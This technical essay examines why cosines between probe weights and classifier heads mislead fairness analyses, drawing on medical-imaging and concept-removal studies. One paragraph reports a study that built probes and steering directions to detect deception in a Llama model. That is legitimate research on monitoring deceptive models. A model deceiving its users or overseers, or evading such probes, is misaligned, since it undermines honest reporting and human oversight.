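### Classifiers with two outputs

A gender classifier can have one weight vector or two. Logistic regression needs only one, for "male". Neural-network software often creates two, one for "male" and one for "female", and stores them as the rows of a weight matrix. The softmax function then turns the two scores into probabilities:

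p(male) = e^(w_M·z + b_M) / (e^(w_M·z + b_M) + e^(w_F·z + b_F))

Adding the same vector v to both rows changes the direction of each row but leaves every probability the same, because it multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by e^(v·z), which cancels.

Suppose an income classifier has weight rows (1, 0) for high income and (−1, 0) for low income, and a gender probe has weights (0, 1). The cosine between the high-income row and the gender probe is 0. Adding (0, 2) to both income rows gives (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The classifier still gives everyone the same probabilities, but the cosine becomes 2/√5 ≈ 0.89. Adding (0, −2) instead would make it −0.89.

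Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that for any two different rows of a softmax classifier, adding some vector v to every row makes their cosine exactly 1, and adding another makes it exactly −1, without changing any probability. In the example above, the original income rows have a cosine of −1. Adding (−2, 0) turns them into (−1, 0) and (−3, 0), which have a cosine of 1.

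This matters for Du and colleagues' comparison of their "Male" and "Positive" vectors. The vectors came from weight matrices, which suggests that each classifier had two rows. If so, each classifier has its own free vector v, which gives even more freedom than in Nielsen's theorem. One could then give the "Male" and "Positive" rows any cosine from −1 to 1 without changing what either classifier predicts.

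In practice, v depends on how the classifier is trained. A loss that depends only on the probabilities moves the two rows by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their sum doesn't change. With an L2 penalty, or if both rows start at zero, the sum ends up at or near zero. The rows are then opposites, or nearly so, and either one gives the right direction. With random starting weights and no penalty, half of the initial sum remains in each row. If this leftover part is the same length as the learned part, the cosine between rows from two such classifiers will average only half of what it should be, and it will also vary randomly. This could have affected the published values of 0.272 and 0.075.

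Subtracting one row from the other fixes this, because the probability of "male" depends only on w_M − w_F and the difference in biases, and adding v to both rows leaves w_M − w_F unchanged. In the example, the difference between the income rows is (2, 0) and its cosine with the gender probe is 0, both before and after the shift.

With three or more groups, as is common for race, subtracting the average of all the rows makes the cosines stable, but they can still mislead. In Nielsen's example with five labels and centred rows, two labels whose rows have a cosine of 0.8 can never tie for the highest probability, because a third label lies between them and is more probable whenever the two are equal. Two other labels, whose rows have a cosine of about −0.6, can tie for the highest probability.

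Nielsen and Grivas (2026) also show, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, that the cosines between all the differences of rows in a softmax classifier determine which rankings of the labels are possible. In a sigmoid classifier, which makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, the cosines between the rows themselves determine which combinations of labels are possible.

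A gender probe and an income probe with one weight vector each amount to a sigmoid classifier with two labels. Their cosine is meaningful in this sense, but only for telling whether the two vectors are parallel. If they aren't, the probes can predict all four combinations of male or female and high or low income, whether the cosine is 0.02, 0.25 or 0.97.

How often each combination occurs depends on the data. If the embeddings are spread equally in every direction and both decision boundaries pass through their centre, the two probes disagree for a share of people equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At a cosine of 0.25 they would disagree for 42% of people, compared with 50% at a cosine of 0.

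### Probe weights and mean differences

Some researchers use the mean difference δ as the gender direction instead of a probe's weights, which adds a further problem when the two are compared. If both are (1, 1), dividing the first number in every embedding by 10 changes δ to (0.1, 1), because δ is a difference between embeddings. The probe's first weight must grow tenfold to keep the predictions the same, so its weights become (10, 1). The cosine between δ and the weights falls from 1 to 0.20, although the people and the predictions have not changed.

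Yao and colleagues prove that the only rule for converting weight vectors into differences between embeddings that works in every coordinate system is a useless one, which turns every weight vector into zero. A cosine between a weight vector and a difference between embeddings therefore needs a stated inner product. They list cosine among the quantities that do not change under rotations and uniform changes of scale, but can change under general changes of coordinates.

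The dot product of the proxy probe's weights with the gender mean difference is the difference between men's and women's average proxy scores, and it stays the same when the geometry changes. In the example, it is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2 before the change and 10 × 0.1 + 1 × 1 = 2 after it. The proxy probe's signal-to-noise ratio is based on this difference, so it doesn't depend on a choice of geometry either.

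### Large weights on features that carry no signal

Even with the units and the penalty fixed, a weight vector doesn't show where the information is. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) explains why with an example from brain recordings. One sensor picks up the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

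In their next example, two groups average 1.5 and −1.5 on the first number, and both average 0 on the second. Within each group, the numbers have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The best linear classifier gives the second number twice the weight of the first, because the second number helps to cancel noise in the first. The classifier's score has a correlation of 0.92 with the group labels, compared with 0.83 for the first number alone and 0.04 for the second.

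This can produce a high cosine between a gender probe and the probe for a useless proxy. Suppose the two groups are men and women, and a clustering algorithm splits people by whether the second number is above or below 0. The second number has the same distribution for men and women, so the proxy labels are independent of gender and match it half the time. The proxy probe's weights are (0, 1), the gender probe's are (1, 2), and their cosine is 0.89. When the cosine is weighted by the covariance of the embeddings, its numerator is 1 × (−0.30) + 2 × 0.15 = 0, so the cosine is 0.

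Haufe and colleagues recommend converting the weights into an "activation pattern" before interpreting them. For a single probe, this means multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix. In the example, this turns (1, 2) into a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly shows that the first number is the one that differs between the groups. Neuroscientists still use this conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, for example, applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity because the raw weights partly serve to cancel correlated noise.

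Converting weights to patterns doesn't stop ordinary cosines from depending on the features' units, since patterns change with the units just as mean differences do. But the dot product of one probe's weights, u, and the other's pattern, Σv, is uᵀΣv, the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine.

### Different methods, same labels

The cosine between two probes depends partly on how they were fitted, because two methods that separate the same classes well can find different directions. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) compared two such methods in a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, using embeddings of 1,024 numbers. The mean difference and the weights of a trained probe each separated the two classes almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The cosine between the two directions averaged 0.85 across the model's layers. It exceeded 0.95 in the earliest layers and was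 lowest near layer 15, where it was still above 0.75.

The study takes this agreement as evidence that a few dimensions separate the classes, and says that it is stronger evidence than either method's accuracy alone. That seems right, given that 0.85 is about 27 standard deviations above the chance level for 1,024 dimensions. But two directions with a cosine of 0.85 are still 32 degrees apart, which leaves a lot of room for a comparison with a third. If a proxy probe has a cosine of 0.25 with one of them, its cosine with the other could be anywhere from

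0.25 × 0.85 − 0.968 × 0.527 = −0.30

to

0.25 × 0.85 + 0.968 × 0.527 = 0.72

According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), such differences arise because the mean difference depends only on the centres of the two classes, whereas logistic regression uses every training example to find a direction that separates them.

The two kinds of direction can affect a model's behavior differently. Bajwa and Poesio fitted a mean-difference direction and a logistic regression direction to examples of honesty and deception in a small Llama model. Both detected deception well on a separate set of deceptive scenarios, with AUROCs of 0.99 for the mean difference and 0.97 for logistic regression. The researchers then added each direction to the model's internal state and measured the change in the model's tendency to judge a transcript deceptive. Adding more of the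 mean difference slightly increased that tendency, while adding more of the logistic regression direction slightly decreased it. Neither effect exceeded 9% of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts.

### Comparisons within one embedding

Supporters of the method can reply that a researcher works with one trained network in one coordinate system, fits all the probes in the same way, and asks whether one cosine is larger than another. Arbitrary choices that affect both cosines equally would then matter less.

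This reply works best for Du and colleagues, who compared two heads on the same frozen encoder. The gender probe was the same in both comparisons, so the right test of whether the fall from 0.272 to 0.075 is real is how much the cosine varies when someone repeats the retraining and refits the linear imitation of the head, not the chance level for random directions. The reply helps Pandey and colleagues less, because their method changes the embedding itself, along with the scale and mixture of its numbers.

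Even with a frozen encoder, the scale of the embedding can decide whether the cosine rises or falls. Suppose the gender probe has weights (1, 1), and retraining changes a linear income head from (1, 0) to (−1, 2). The cosine with the gender probe falls from 0.71 to 0.32, which looks like an improvement. If the encoder had stored the first number at ten times the size, the equivalent gender probe would have weights (0.1, 1), and the equivalent income heads would have weights (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 2). The cosine would then rise from 0.10 to 0.99. Standardising the embedding would remove this dependence on scale, but the cosine could still change if the network had stored different linear combinations of the same numbers.

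Yao and colleagues accept part of the reply. Training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles inside that network are facts about it. A bank that audits a single deployed model can legitimately report them. But if the angles change when the network is rewritten without changing its predictions, they describe those weights and the training run that produced them, not the function the network computes. A more general conclusion, such as that a debiasing method makes networks rely less on gender, requires evidence that the angles are stable across random seeds and training runs. Du and colleagues provide such evidence for fairness, reporting five runs in which the parity ratio ranged from 0.917 to 0.931, but they give no such range for the cosines.

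## Whether a small cosine shows that the task ignores the protected attribute

Even after a researcher has settled every choice of scale, penalty and fitting method, a right angle between the income head's weight vector and the gender probe's does not by itself show that the head ignores gender. Medical imaging researchers have similarly argued about whether a network uses the information its embeddings contain.

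### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. On chest X-rays from datasets not used in training, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.99. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this, and the researchers could not identify which features the networks used. Predicting race from body-mass index alone gave an AUROC of 0.55, and predicting it from the patients' diagnoses gave at most 0.61.

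Gichoya and colleagues called this ability an "enormous risk" for medical imaging models. Earlier studies had found that X-ray models make different errors for different racial groups, and Gichoya's team argued that the models appear to use race in producing those differences. Their own study measured no new disparities.

They also fitted a race classifier to the features of a network trained to detect disease, and it worked even when race and disease were only weakly correlated. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that this doesn't show that the disease head uses race. They compared the method to a medical test that never misses a case but has an unknown rate of false alarms. If the race classifier fails, the head has no race information to use, but its success doesn't establish whether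 the head uses that information.

Glocker and colleagues illustrated this with points that have a colour and a shape, and described three ways the two classification tasks can be related. The weight vectors below are examples of each.

| Relation between the tasks | Weights for colour | Weights for shape | Cosine | Can a new classifier find shape in a colour network's features? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
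| Separate features | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | No |
| Same features, different weights | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | Yes |
| Correlated outputs | (1, 1) | (1, 0.8) | 0.99 | Yes |

A network trained on colour can discard the feature that determines shape if the two tasks use separate features. If the tasks share features, the network has to keep both, so a new classifier can recover shape perfectly even though shape is irrelevant to colour. A probe's accuracy can't distinguish this harmless case from correlated outputs, but in these examples the angle can, which is probably the best reason to measure angles as well as accuracy.

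### What the X-ray networks revealed

Glocker and colleagues froze four networks and fitted a race classifier to each network's features. The table gives the AUROC for separating each racial group from the other two.

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
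| Objects in everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs had not been trained on X-rays, yet race could be predicted from its features as accurately as from those of the disease networks. So a successful race classifier doesn't show that a network learned to recognise race while learning to detect disease. The disease head could still be using race, though, because a head can use any information in its features, regardless of how it got there.

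The researchers therefore looked at the principal components of the disease network's 1,024 features, the directions along which the features vary most. The first component separated sick patients from healthy ones. Men and women had similar distributions along this component, and only one of the three comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference.

Glocker and colleagues also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Sex dominated its first principal component, disease its second, and race its third and fourth. Principal components are always at right angles, whatever the data, so the right angles here are not evidence, as the researchers suggested they may be, that the three outputs are largely unrelated. Better evidence is that no two groups differed significantly along the disease component.

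The disease network's output scores for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, differed significantly between Black patients and each of the other groups. Even though Glocker and colleagues had rebalanced the test data by race, age and how common each disease was, the network detected 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network used race, but warned that their plots could miss weak associations. They also noted that errors in the recorded diagnoses could contribute to such gaps.

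### What a linear head responds to

Comparing output scores doesn't require a race probe or a gender probe. For a linear head with weights w and constant b, men's average score is w·μ_M + b and women's is w·μ_F + b, where μ_M and μ_F are the average embeddings of the two groups. The constant cancels, so the difference is

w·μ_M − w·μ_F = w·δ

where δ is the mean difference. The two groups therefore have the same average score exactly when the head's weights are at right angles to δ.

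A gender probe's weights usually point in a different direction from δ. An unpenalised probe points roughly along the Fisher direction, which is δ multiplied by the inverse of the within-group covariance. The difference matters when the embedding's dimensions are correlated.

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. Within each gender, both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The first number averages 1 higher for men than for women, and the second has the same average for both, so the difference in means is δ = (1, 0). The best gender probe has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting some of the second number cancels noise in the first. The table compares two possible income heads.

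| | Head (0.8, 1) | Head (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the gender probe | 0 | −0.62 |
| Cosine with δ | 0.62 | 0 |
| Gap between average scores, in standard deviations | 0.47 | 0 |
| AUROC of the income score for predicting gender | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Mahalanobis cosine with the gender probe | 0.36 | 0 |

The head (0.8, 1) is at right angles to the gender probe, but it still scores men higher on average. The gap between the average scores is w·δ = 0.8. The standard deviation of scores within each gender is √(0.8² + 1² + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8) = 1.71, so the gap is 0.8/1.71 = 0.47 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed within each gender, there are equal numbers of men and women, and the head approves the top quarter, it approves about 32% of men and 18% of women.

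The head (0, 1) gives no weight to the first number, the only one on which men and women differ. Its cosine with the gender probe is −0.62 only because the probe uses the second number to cancel noise. Choosing the head whose cosine is closer to zero would therefore mean choosing the one that does use the first number.

The Mahalanobis cosine ranks the two heads correctly. When the gender probe points along the Fisher direction, the formula derived earlier shows that this cosine is zero if and only if w·δ is zero. The ordinary cosine has this property only if the probe points along δ, which happens, for instance, when the embedding varies equally in every direction within each group or when the probe has a very strong L2 penalty. So the fall from 0.272 to 0.075 that Du and colleagues reported doesn't by itself show that the gap between average scores shrank.

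Anyone who knows people's genders can calculate w·δ by running the model and comparing men's and women's average scores. The same comparison works for nonlinear heads, which have no single weight vector.

### From equal averages to equal decisions

As an earlier example showed, groups with equal average scores can still have different approval rates, and the gap depends on the threshold. Suppose men's and women's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 2 for men and 1 for women. The head approves 31% of men and 16% of women at a threshold of 1, but half of each group at a threshold of 0.

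If both groups' embeddings are normally distributed with the same covariance, w·δ = 0 guarantees equal approval rates at every threshold, because the two groups' scores then have the same distribution. More generally, equal average scores are enough whenever the groups' score distributions differ at most by a shift.

*FairSSL* (2025), which proposes a way to train fairer embeddings, addresses this by limiting both the difference between the groups' average scores and the spread within each group. A bound of this kind follows from the shape of the logistic function, whose slope is never more than 1/4. The difference between men's and women's average predicted probabilities is at most

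(|w·δ| + σ_M + σ_F)/4

where σ_M and σ_F are the standard deviations of the scores in each group. This bound is loose. With equal averages and standard deviations of 0.5, it still allows a difference of 25 percentage points.

Gaps in error rates require a different mean difference δ. The true positive rate, for example, covers only people who actually have high incomes, so the relevant δ is between high-earning men and high-earning women. A head can be orthogonal to this δ but not to the overall one, or vice versa.

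### Encoding and fairness gaps in many models

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that the accuracy of an attribute probe is related to fairness, even though a network can encode an attribute without using it. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays, covering every combination of four diagnostic tasks, four demographic attributes, six training algorithms, 12 sets of training settings and three random seeds. Some of the algorithms were designed to remove demographic information or to protect the worst-served group.

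For each network, the researchers recorded the AUROC of a linear probe for the attribute and compared it with the gap between groups in the rate of the more harmful error. That error was a false positive for "No Finding", which means that the patient is healthy, and a missed case for diseases.

| Task | Attribute | Correlation between probe AUROC and fairness gap |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
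| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | Age | 0.81 |
| Effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | Sex | 0.59 |

These correlations are strong, but the reported p-values imply that each is based on roughly 24 to 34 data points, far fewer than the 3,456 networks. The algorithms are also a possible common cause. An algorithm that removes demographic information may narrow the fairness gap in other ways, for example by changing what the network learns about the disease.

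Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. But they add that encoding an attribute "does not necessarily imply a fairness violation", because a network may not use the information for its prediction. Glocker and colleagues make the same argument.

The two studies are compatible because the gap between average scores depends on three things:

|w·δ| = |w| × |δ| × |cos(w, δ)|

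For a given |w|, a smaller mean difference lowers the largest gap the head can produce, and the angle determines how close the head comes to that maximum. In the example with two income heads, δ has length 1 and the head (0.8, 1) has length 1.28, so its gap could be at most 1.28, but it is actually 0.8. Networks that encode an attribute more weakly should tend to have smaller gaps, but a single network can encode the attribute strongly and still have no gap.

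*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary disease network with a foundation model, a large network that others can build on, trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. The study made four comparisons between groups on each of the three principal components most related to disease, to see where in the features the groups differed and by how much. Ten of the 12 comparisons were significant in the foundation model, compared with four in the ordinary network.

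Detectors built on the foundation model also had larger disparities. Their performance, measured as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, was 10.7% to 11.6% below their average for effusion in Black patients, and 6.8% to 7.8% below it for "no finding" in women. One would expect this if a gap arises when groups differ in the directions the head relies on. But the study compared only two sets of features, and the foundation model's detectors were also worse overall.

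### A bound without an angle

Shkabrii and colleagues prove a limit on the gap for linear heads. Their theorem uses a measure of linear dependence between the embedding and the protected attribute. For two groups, that measure reduces to the length of δ, and the theorem becomes

gap between average outputs ≤ B × √(K × d_f) × |δ|

Here B is the largest absolute weight in the head, K is the number of outputs, and d_f is the number of embedding dimensions the head can use. FairSplit lowers d_f by moving dimensions into the Sensitive Space.

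The bound holds because the gap is at most the norm of the head's weights times |δ|, whatever the angle. The head has K × d_f weights, each of size at most B, so their norm is at most B√(K × d_f) and the gap is at most B√(K × d_f) |δ|.

The limit was 2.0 times the actual gap on the Adult data and 2.4 times on the celebrity faces. On the COMPAS data, which has four groups, one with only 5% of the people, it was 14.3 times the gap. The limit applies to average scores before any threshold, so it doesn't bound the difference in approval rates.

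A guarantee that doesn't rely on an angle is more useful when a model moves to a new population. Yang and colleagues tested ways to choose a network for new hospitals using only data from the original one. Choosing the network whose features revealed the least about the attribute led to smaller fairness gaps at the new hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital. This may be because a favourable angle between w and δ can disappear when δ changes, whereas a small δ limits the gap at any angle.

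The link between encoding and fairness is much weaker in Shkabrii and colleagues' Adult results. Across their nine training methods, the linear gender probe's accuracy correlates at only 0.14 with the demographic parity gap. Its correlation with the gap in true positive rates is 0.52, but this falls to 0.06 without FairSplit. Nine methods are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that the correlations found in X-rays don't necessarily hold for other data.

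### Equal scores that depend on gender

A model can use gender to reach equal approval rates. Men in the Adult data have high incomes more often than women, so a model that predicts income well would approve more men unless something offset the difference. The model could offset it by rejecting more of the high-earning men or approving more of the low-earning women, and distinguishing men from women would help it do either.

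Fair Mixup, which nearly eliminated the parity gap on Adult, may be an example. Shkabrii and colleagues found that its gap in true positive rates was 32.6 points, compared with 9.3 for the ordinary model. Such an offset would also explain why a linear probe found gender more easily in Fair Mixup's embedding than in the ordinary model's.

FairSplit's parity gap was about as small, and its true positive rate gap was only 8.2 points. This apparent improvement may be partly because few of its scores reached the threshold. The researchers note that predicted scores on Adult cluster in a narrow range below 0.5, and a model that approves almost nobody has small gaps of both kinds.

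Differences can also cancel within a single linear head. The gap w·δ adds one term for each number in the embedding. If w = (1, −1) and δ = (1, 1), men gain a point on the first number and lose one on the second. Men and women then have the same average score, even though the head uses two numbers that both differ by gender. At a bank where δ is (1, 0.5), the same head would give men an average score 0.5 higher.

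*Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) measures this cancellation in medical image classifiers. It compares each feature's contribution to the score between groups of patients with the same diagnosis, then calculates what fraction of the total difference disappears when the contributions are added up. The study uses this ratio as a diagnostic and not as a measure of fairness, since the gap between groups can be large even when cancellation is low.

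Like the ordinary cosine, this measure depends on how the network stores its information. In the example above, another network could store the sum and the difference of the two numbers instead. Men and women would then differ only on the sum, and the head would use only the difference, so there would be nothing to cancel even though every prediction would be the same.

### Removing the attribute and rerunning the head

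A more direct test is to remove the linearly encoded gender information from the embeddings, run the unchanged head on the result and check whether its predictions change. The test measures different things depending on which direction the researcher removes.

Suppose the researcher removes the gender probe's direction w_A, as one round of nullspace projection does. A person's income score then changes by

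−(z·w_A) × (w·w_A) / |w_A|²

This is zero for everyone when the cosine between w and w_A is zero. If the researcher removes the mean difference δ instead, the score changes by

−(z·δ) × (w·δ) / |δ|²

which is zero for everyone when w·δ is zero. The ordinary cosine and the gap in average scores therefore correspond to two different interventions.

Removing the gender probe's direction leaves every score from the income head (0.8, 1) unchanged, so this head appears to ignore gender even though it still favours men. The same removal creates a gender gap in the scores from the income head (0, 1), which had none before. The new score is 0.49 times the first number plus 0.61 times the second, and men now average 0.47 standard deviations higher than women.

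Removing δ avoids this problem because it deletes the first number and leaves the second unchanged. The head (0.8, 1) loses its gap, and the head (0, 1) gives the same scores as before. The erasure method LEACE also changes each embedding only by a multiple of δ when there are two groups, so it can change scores only if w·δ is nonzero.

### When the attribute and the target are correlated

Even this test can't separate gender from income when the two are correlated. Suppose an embedding contains a single number, 1 for high earners and 0 for everyone else. In the Adult data, men's average would be 0.198 higher than women's. Removing this difference means removing the only number, so every prediction becomes the same, even though the head used only income.

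A change in predictions therefore shows that the head relies on something whose average differs between men and women. It doesn't show that the head relies on gender beyond what income explains. To separate the two, a researcher can use the earlier split of δ into c + βt, where c compares men and women with the same income label, t compares high and low earners of the same gender, and β is the difference in the rate of high incomes. If c is the same at both income levels, then

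w·δ = w·c + β(w·t)

If a head scores high earners 2 points above low earners of the same gender, income alone produces a gender gap of 0.198 × 2, or about 0.4 points. The rest of the gap, w·c, is the difference between men and women with the same income label, and it could reflect working hours or occupation instead of gender.

The correlation also means that treating the groups equally lowers accuracy. Shkabrii and colleagues cite a theorem that the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in their base rates minus the parity gap. On Adult, with no parity gap, the two error rates would sum to at least 19.8 percentage points. The researchers also varied the base-rate difference in a set of face photographs while keeping everything else fixed. FairSplit reduced average precision by 0.9 points when the difference was 5 points, and by 6.7 points when it was 45.

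Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to make the intervention more selective. Their method, SPLICE, also known as SPLINCE, looks for a projection P that satisfies two conditions:

P × Cov(z, attribute) = 0

P × Cov(z, target) = Cov(z, target)

SPLICE applies a projection that removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the attribute, while keeping the covariance between the embedding and the target exactly the same. Among the projections that do both, SPLICE uses the one that changes the embeddings least.

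Suppose an embedding has two uncorrelated numbers, each with variance 1. Gender is correlated only with the first, and income's covariances with the first and second numbers are in the ratio 3 to 4. LEACE sets the first number to 0, which also removes that number's covariance with income. SPLICE replaces the first number with 0.75 times the second. The new first number has the same covariance with income as the old one but no covariance with gender.

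This doesn't recover any lost information, since both results depend only on the second number. Holsteg and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear head refitted without a penalty makes identical predictions after either one. The choice between them matters only if the researcher refits the head with a penalty or keeps the original head.

SPLICE has no solution if the embedding's covariances with the attribute and with the target point in the same direction, as in the embedding that contained only income. The closer the two directions are, the more SPLICE has to distort the embedding to satisfy both conditions.

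In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a language model to recognise professors from short biographies, then removed gender from its embeddings. They varied the correlation between being a professor and being male in the training data, and tested on biographies without this correlation. As the correlation grew, a head refitted with an L2 penalty was more accurate after SPLICE than after the other removal methods. Their theorem implies that this advantage must come from the penalty.

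Another experiment, which left the heads of three Llama language models unchanged, was meant to remove gender stereotypes but keep facts about gender. The models completed sentences about people in various occupations, and the researchers measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on two scores for each occupation, one for stereotypes (such as plumbers being male) and one for facts (such as a waitress being female).

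Before the intervention, raising the stereotype score by one unit multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After each of three removal methods, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no effect. The effect of the factual score varied much more. SAL in the table below amounts to mean projection when there are two groups.

| Factor by which the factual score multiplies the odds of "he" | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
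|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 15.7 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| SAL | 5.9 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| LEACE | 12.1 | 16.3 | 7.7 |
| SPLICE | 24.3 | 33.2 | 13.4 |

All three methods removed the same linear trace and used the same head, but they gave different results for how much the model's use of factual gender depends on that trace. In the two Llama 2 models, SPLICE made the factual effect stronger than it was originally, so it did more than remove stereotypes. Holsteg and colleagues acknowledge that preserving the covariance can distort the embeddings and that they have no theory of when it should work better than LEACE.
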